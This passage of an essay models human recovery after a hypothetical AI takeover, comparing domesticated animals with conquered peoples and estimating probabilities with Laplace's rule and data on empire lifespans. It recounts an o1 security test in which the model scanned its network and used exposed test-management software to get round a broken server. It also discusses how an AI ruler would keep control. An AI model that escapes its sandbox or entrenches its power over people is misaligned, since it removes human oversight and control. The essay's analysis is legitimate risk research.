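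In a second test, seven models were asked whether to give the only dose of a life-saving medicine to a human or a chimpanzee. Human participants in an earlier study had favoured the human every time. When the two patients had equal mental abilities, all seven models were neutral. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five models preferred to save it and two stayed neutral. An AI ruler that valued beings by their abilities would put itself well ahead of humans. The finding is fragile, because the questions drew attention to mental ability, which may have led the models to give it more weight, and because in a different test the same models nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs.

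A model's actions may differ from its stated views. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. One customer, for example, wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. An agent choosing at random would have avoided harming animals 65 percent of the time. No model beat that rate, though Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7 percent. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided harm 19 percent of the time. Telling the models that they worked for a travel company that cared about animals raised the rates by 17 to 77 percentage points.

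The low scores are less damning than they look, because the researchers deliberately made the harmful outing the best match for each request. They used only 13 scenarios, and nobody has tested how often human travel agents would have booked the bullfight.

These tests are very weak evidence of how an AI in power would behave. The models were answering questions or serving a customer, had nothing of their own at stake, and were dealing with animals that could not object. The most relevant result may be how much the models' behaviour changed when their instructions included a few lines about the employer's values. That is encouraging as long as people write the instructions, but under AI rule people would no longer be writing them.

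Even if persuasion worked, humans might gain only protection that the AI could later withdraw. Algeria, by contrast, gained its own government and army at independence. To give humans the equivalent, an AI would have to let them hold something it could not take back.

### Outlasting the ruler's institutions

Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the last of Poland among themselves in 1795. Poles rose against Russia in 1830 and 1863 and lost both times. Then the First World War brought down all three empires, and in 1918 Poland became independent again after 123 years. Poles had to fight for their new borders, but they had not destroyed any of the empires. They had kept their language, their church and the idea of a Polish state, so they were ready to rebuild one when the empires fell.

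Animals have outlasted many human institutions but gained little from it. Human power over cattle has never depended on any one government, so no revolution or civil war has ended it. When Rome fell, for example, its cattle got new owners. Wolves and elk have done well in the zone around Chernobyl since people abandoned it in 1986, which suggests what might happen if humans disappeared altogether. But humans still exist and could return to the zone.

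AI rule might resemble an empire, or it might be more like human rule over cattle. If one central system governed everything, a fault in it or a war could end its rule. If millions of systems shared power, the others could take over from any that failed, and humans would remain under AI rule, as cattle remained under human rule after Rome fell.

People would also have to survive the collapse of AI rule. The Poles could still grow their own food in 1918. If AI systems had run the farms, water supply and power stations for a century, few humans might know how to run them, and the end of AI rule could be catastrophic. Communities that kept practising the old skills, even when AI did the work better, would have the best chance of taking over.

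### Humans as the makers of AI

Carlsmith's most important objection to the chimpanzee comparison was that humans will help to shape AI. Some people go further and conclude that what happened to other animals is irrelevant, because humans can simply build AI systems that want humans to stay in charge.

The usual reply is that AI developers don't write a system's goals directly in code. A model begins as billions of numbers, mostly set at random. Software tries the model on a task, scores the result and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that should improve the score. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the numbers amount to a program that does the task well, though its developers can explain only parts of how it works.

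Such a search can produce habits that nobody asked for. Yudkowsky's example is a security test that OpenAI ran in 2024 on o1, a model it had trained to solve hard problems. The model was supposed to break into a server and read a hidden text, but a bug kept the server from starting. The model scanned the network, found that someone had left the software managing the test open to it, and used that software to start a new copy of the server that printed the text. The model did no harm, but although OpenAI had rewarded it for right answers, it had also learned not to give up when a task looked impossible.

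The reply is right that training does not let developers specify goals exactly, but they can still influence them. Dmitri Belyaev could not have written a gene for tameness, but he got tame foxes by choosing which ones to breed. Modern AI models also learn from a vast amount of human writing, so their values are unlikely to be a random draw from all possible values.

After a takeover, the ruling AI would control any further training of its own systems, but people would still know how to make another AI. If they could get enough chips and electricity without the ruler noticing, they might be able to build an ally, which no conquered people could ever do before. The ruler would know this too, and would probably guard the chips more closely than anything else.

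### Which routes need a small gap

Copying the ruler's methods would be the first route to close as the intelligence gap widened. People can copy only methods they understand, and they have to copy them faster than the ruler invents new ones.

Withholding labour also requires a small gap in ability between ruler and ruled, but only in the work that keeps the ruler going, such as repairing power lines. Strikes could work until robots could do those jobs, so people would have to strike early, perhaps before most of them felt they had lost anything.

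Whether an alliance with an AI system would help humans depends less on how far AI systems are ahead of humans than on how evenly the systems are matched with one another. A small human contribution can decide a contest between two equally matched systems, even if both are much stronger than the humans. If one system is far ahead of the rest, human help makes no difference.

Persuasion can work even when the ruler is far more capable than the ruled, as Hinton's example of a mother and her baby shows. A people can also outlast a much stronger ruler, as the Poles outlasted the Russian Empire without having to match its army. Recovery under a ruler far more intelligent than humans would therefore depend mainly on whether the AI systems became divided, cared somewhat about people, or failed in a way that people survived. Humans could do little to bring about any of these after a takeover.

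## Turning the two records into probabilities

A forecaster can estimate the chance of recovery from either the animal record or the conquest record. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but choosing the inputs is harder. Nobody has measured some of the most important ones, so the forecaster has to use illustrative guesses.

### What zero recoveries can support

No domesticated species has recovered. The number of such species depends on the definition, so the figure of 40 used here is illustrative. A base rate of 0 out of 40 does not show that recovery is impossible. If each species had an independent 7 percent chance of recovering, there would still be about a 1 in 18 chance that none did.

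The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a less drastic estimate in the eighteenth century, now called the rule of succession. If something has happened in none of N cases, and the forecaster knows nothing else about it, the chance that it happens in the next case is

1 / (N + 2)

With 40 species, that is 1/42, or 2.4 percent.

The formula follows from treating the unknown chance of recovery as a mark placed at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each species then gets a pin dropped at random on the line, and it recovers if its pin lands to the left of the mark. So far all 40 pins have landed to the right. The mark and the pins make 41 points, which divide the line into 42 gaps, and the next pin is equally likely to land in any of them. Only the first gap is to the left of the mark, so the next species has a 1 in 42 chance of recovering. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* makes much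 the same argument with billiard balls.

Laplace used the rule to put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at about 1.8 million to one. Zabell (1989) recounts in *The Rule of Succession* that John Venn, John Maynard Keynes and many others ridiculed it. Some of the ridicule was unfair, because Laplace added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident. Similarly, knowing that cattle can't make weapons or plan a revolt should lower the estimate much more than adding a 41st species to the list.

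The rule also assumes that every chance of recovery from 0 to 1 was equally likely to begin with. Arbital suggests that Laplace should perhaps have treated "always" and "never" as especially likely. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that species under human rule cannot recover. If recovery is impossible, 40 failures in a row are certain. If it is possible and every chance is equally likely, the probability of 40 failures is 1/41. After the 40 failures, the odds that recovery is impossible are therefore 41 to 1, and the chance that the next species will recover is 1/42 × 1/42, or about 0.06 percent. Laplace's rule gives an estimate 42 times as high from the same 40 species.

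### Forty species with the same ruler

The figure of 2.4 percent is a sensible starting point for the next species that humans domesticate, but all 40 domesticated species have had the same ruler, and AI would be a new one. Similarly, forty tenants who never get their deposits back from one landlord have learned a lot about that landlord but much less about landlords in general. If the 40 species count as a single case of one species dominating others, N is 1 and the chance of recovery is 1/3, or 33 percent.

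The right number of cases is probably somewhere between 1 and 40, since camels and chickens lived under different owners on different continents. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for cases that resemble one another, which replaces N with

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between cases. Even a correlation of 0.1, again only an illustration, shrinks 40 species to about 8 independent cases and raises the chance of recovery to 10 percent. No one knows the real correlation, and a second dominant species would be needed to measure it.

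Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, faced a similar problem when using humanity's effect on other species to estimate the risk from superhuman AI. By one estimate, half of all large animal species died out soon after humans reached them. But no other great ape has caused a wave of extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also divided the 50 percent by eight, the number of living great ape species, which gives about 6 percent. Dividing by 450 primate species instead gives 0.1 percent.

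This adjustment makes sense for estimating the chance of takeover, because most clever animals have never taken over anything, but it would be a mistake for estimating the chance of recovery. Chimpanzees, for example, have never ruled another species, so no species has had the chance to recover from their rule. Adding other apes to the sample would make it larger without adding evidence about what happens after a takeover.

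### Counting years instead of species

Laplace's rule gives the hamster, captive since 1930, the same weight as cattle, which humans have controlled for about 10,000 years. An estimate based on time under human control avoids this. It assumes that cattle have the same small, unknown chance of recovery every year, and that every value of that chance is equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence. Statisticians call the second assumption a flat prior. The estimate takes four steps.

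1. If the yearly chance of recovery is λ, the chance of getting through T years without one is very nearly e^(−λT).
2. Every λ started with the same weight, so after T years without a recovery, each has a weight of e^(−λT). Adding up these weights for all values of λ gives 1/T.
3. For another t years to pass without a recovery, the weights become e^(−λ(T + t)), which add up to 1/(T + t).
4. Dividing the second total by the first gives the chance of no recovery in the next t years, which is T/(T + t).

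With 10,000 years behind them, the chance that cattle do not recover in the next 1,000 is 10,000/11,000, or 91 percent.

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) recommend the same formula because the original rule's answer depends on how time is divided into trials. In their example, a region has had no earthquakes for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3, while a colleague who treats it as ten yearly trials gets 11/21, or about 52 percent. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2, which is what T/(T + t) gives when the past and future periods are equal.

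They also warn against using the formula when the forecast covers a much longer period than the observations. It gives cattle only a 9 percent chance of staying under human control for the next 100,000 years, and a 1 percent chance for the next million. These low figures are not a reason to expect cattle to escape human control, because they follow from the flat prior. That prior spreads its weight over all possible yearly chances of recovery and puts no probability on a chance of exactly zero, so the formula treats eventual recovery as certain.

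Other priors give different answers. If the starting weight of each λ is proportional to λ^(a − 1), the chance of no recovery becomes (T/(T + t))^a. The prior is flat when *a* is 1, and a smaller *a* gives more weight to low yearly chances.

| Value of *a* (illustrative) | No recovery in 1,000 years | No recovery in 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 30% |
| 1 (flat prior) | 91% | 9% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |

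The prior makes a modest difference over 1,000 years and a huge one over 100,000. A forecaster could also start with even odds that recovery is impossible, as with the 40 species, but the result would again depend on the length of a trial. Ten trials of a millennium each would give a 92 percent chance that cattle never recover, and 10,000 trials of a year each would give 99.99 percent. The record of cattle is therefore long enough to help forecast the next thousand years, but not to show whether their position is permanent.

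In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised an equivalent rule, which predicts how much longer something will last purely from how long it has lasted already. He applied it to Broadway plays, the Berlin Wall and the human species. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, showed that the usual derivations don't justify the rule. Once the age is known, the forecast depends entirely on prior beliefs about how long such things last, and the rule is suitable only for things with no identifiable time scale.

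Caves gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10 percent chance of winning by 2005. Giving them a one-in-thirty chance each season, because there were about thirty clubs, produces 26 percent. They won in 2005. A single win proves little, but the second method is better because it uses some knowledge of how baseball works.

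AI rule might have a faster time scale than human rule over cattle. Freitas-Groff assumes that superhuman AI would move faster than humans and adjusts the number of years to match. If wars and breakdowns among AI systems came ten times as fast as among human rulers, the next 1,000 years would hold as many of them as 10,000 years of human rule. The formula would then give a 50 percent chance of no recovery. (The factor of ten is illustrative.)

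The 91 percent figure is a forecast about cattle. Applying it to people assumes that AI systems would control people about as securely as people control cattle, and another 10,000 years of cattle farming would not test that assumption.

### How long empires last

Empires at least supply many different rulers. In 2011 the scientist Samuel Arbesman analysed 41 that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. As Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* explains, they lasted 220 years on average, and their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution. In such a distribution, the share that last at least t years is

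e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average lifespan. An empire is then equally likely to fall in its 20th year and its 200th, provided it gets that far. With an average of 220 years, about 1 percent would last 1,000 years.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires and found a distribution of the same shape but a longer average lifespan, 298 years, which implies that 3.5 percent last a millennium. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper about the likely ages of alien civilisations, gives an average lifespan of 336 years for human civilisations, based on a sample it describes as unrepresentative.

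These averages depend a good deal on what historians count as one empire. Ciliberti's data treat Rome and Byzantium as a single empire but every Chinese dynasty as a new one, so the fall of the Ming counts as an end and the fall of Rome in the west does not. Elam, in what is now Iran, was the only one of Arbesman's 41 empires to reach 1,000 years, but it lasted about 2,000 in Ciliberti's data. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) lists more than 440 states but leaves out Elam and others whose dates or statehood were too uncertain.

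The risk may not be constant either. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that premodern states became steadily more likely to end over their first two centuries, after which the risk levelled off. Its sample was much larger than Arbesman's, at 324 states according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. So an exponential curve is probably too simple for young states, but it may describe old ones reasonably well.

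### When one ruler replaces another

The end of an empire often doesn't free its subjects. The Persians overthrew Egypt's last native pharaoh around 343 BCE. Macedonians, Romans, Arabs, Ottomans and the British later ruled the country, and Egyptians often call Mohamed Naguib, who became president in 1953, the first of their own people to govern it since the pharaohs. A dataset of empires would include several endings in that time, but most of them only replaced one foreign ruler of Egypt with another.

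The political scientist Rein Taagepera, who compiled the data that Arbesman used, noted that new states with a different identity have tended to replace collapsed empires. Kemp's list includes changes of dynasty in China and Rome's change from republic to empire, which didn't free China's subject peoples or Rome's provinces. Kemp hopes that later versions will record what each ending involved. Until then, any estimate of the share of endings that freed the subjects is a guess.

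Suppose that the end of an empire frees its subjects one time in four, and that each successor lasts as long on average as the empire it replaced. Both assumptions are illustrative. An empire ends every 220 years on average, so liberation comes every 880 years on average. The chance of going 1,000 years without liberation is e^(−1000/880), or 32 percent. The table applies the same correction to all three averages.

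| Source of the average | Average lifespan (years) | Empires lasting 1,000 years | Subjects still not free after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 220 | 1.1% | 32% |
| Ciliberti | 298 | 3.5% | 43% |
| *Contact Inequality* | 336 | 5.1% | 48% |

The guess about how often subjects pass to a new ruler affects the result more than the choice of dataset. With Arbesman's average, the result is 10 percent if half of all endings free the subjects and 63 percent if only a tenth do. So even the comparison with conquest is less reassuring than a list of fallen empires makes it seem.

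### Mixing the two records

A forecaster who is unsure which comparison to trust can give the species comparison a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the conquest comparison the rest:

P(no recovery) = w × P(species) + (1 − w) × P(conquest)

Here *w* is the probability that recovery under AI rule would work as it does for animals under human rule. The table uses 91 percent for the species comparison. For the conquest comparison, it uses Arbesman's average, first without the correction for new rulers (1 percent) and then with it (32 percent).

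| Weight on the species comparison (illustrative) | No recovery in 1,000 years, uncorrected | No recovery in 1,000 years, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 62% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 85% |

All of these figures assume that a takeover has already happened. Someone who thought a takeover had a 20 percent chance and used the corrected figure at equal weights would put the chance of AI rule lasting at least 1,000 years at about 12 percent.

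The estimate depends far more on the weight than on the data. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the uncorrected estimate from 10 to 82 percent. At equal weights, replacing Arbesman's average with Ciliberti's, which comes from four times as many empires, moves it only from 46 to 47 percent (and the corrected estimate from 62 to 67). Changing *a* in the prior for cattle from 1 to 0.5 adds about two points.

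The result also depends on how the two records are averaged. The formula treats the two comparisons as rival theories, one of which is right. But AI rule might fall between them, with a yearly chance of recovery halfway between the two records' rates. If the yearly chance is one in 10,000 for cattle and one in 220 for empires, the formula gives a 46 percent chance of no recovery in 1,000 years, while the halfway rate gives 10 percent. Freitas-Groff's results vary even more with the method. For the share of other species' resources that a newly dominant species captures within the equivalent of fifty years, the ordinary weighted average of the estimates is 6 percent and the geometric mean is 0.014 percent.

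In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of estimate. They argue that human extinction by AI resembles no past event, so analysts must choose a reference class by intuition. Animal extinctions in particular, in their view, are no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

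They are right about that, but recovery is a narrower question, about what usually happens after control is lost, and the animal and conquest records both contain many cases of weaker parties in that position. Their complaint about intuition still applies to *w*. A government that banned something because the chance of permanent AI rule was "62 percent" would be relying on a number that another analyst could honestly put at 38 or 85. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree. If one says 40 percent and the other 80, they probably disagree about the weight, which they can argue about directly.

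### What should set the weight

The weight given to the species comparison should depend on the kind of intelligence gap as well as its size. Unlike cattle, people can accumulate knowledge, so the comparison deserves less weight while people under AI rule can still do research and teach one another, and more if the AI stops them.

The weight should also depend on which of the routes conquered peoples used would still be open. For an AI system that needs human engineers and has strong AI rivals, a weight of 0.2 might be reasonable, which gives a corrected estimate of 44 percent. For a single system that builds and repairs its own machines, a weight of 0.9 and an estimate of 85 percent seem more plausible. These weights are also illustrative, but people could debate them using evidence from power stations and chip factories.

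Each century under AI rule without recovery would also be a reason to put more weight on the species comparison, and so to expect the rule to continue. Suppose people started with equal weights and then lived under AI rule for 300 years without recovering. The chance of such a long wait was 97 percent on the species comparison and only 26 percent on the uncorrected conquest comparison, so the weight on the species comparison should rise from 0.5 to about 0.79.

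Whether the ruler keeps improving may matter most, because both calculations assume that the yearly chance of recovery follows a fixed pattern. For empires it may even get worse for the ruler with time. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fitted one equation to the territory of fourteen empires:

growth in territory = r × x × (1 − e^(αt))

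Here x is the empire's territory, r is how fast it would expand without the burden of administration and coordination, and t is the time since its peak (negative before the peak). The term e^(αt) is that burden, which grows at a rate of α a year. The empire expands until the peak, when the burden starts to outweigh the gains, and then shrinks. For Britain the fitted α is about 7 percent. Its Colonial Service grew at a similar rate, from roughly 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

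The equation describes the rise and fall of these empires well, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. All fourteen empires were already known to have shrunk, and Roman and colleagues measured Nazi Germany's burden by the square root of its GDP, although a larger economy usually helps a country fight. If they are right about the cause, an AI ruler might escape it, because copies of a single administrator might coordinate far better than colonial officers did.

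Suppose an AI ruler started out no more secure than an empire, with a 1 in 880 chance each year that humans would regain control, and improved itself enough to halve that chance every century (an illustrative rate). However long the rule lasted, the yearly chances would add up to no more than about 0.16, so the chance that humans never regained control would be e^(−0.16), or 85 percent. This estimate gives no weight to the species comparison. Three-quarters of the humans' chance of regaining control would fall in the first two centuries.
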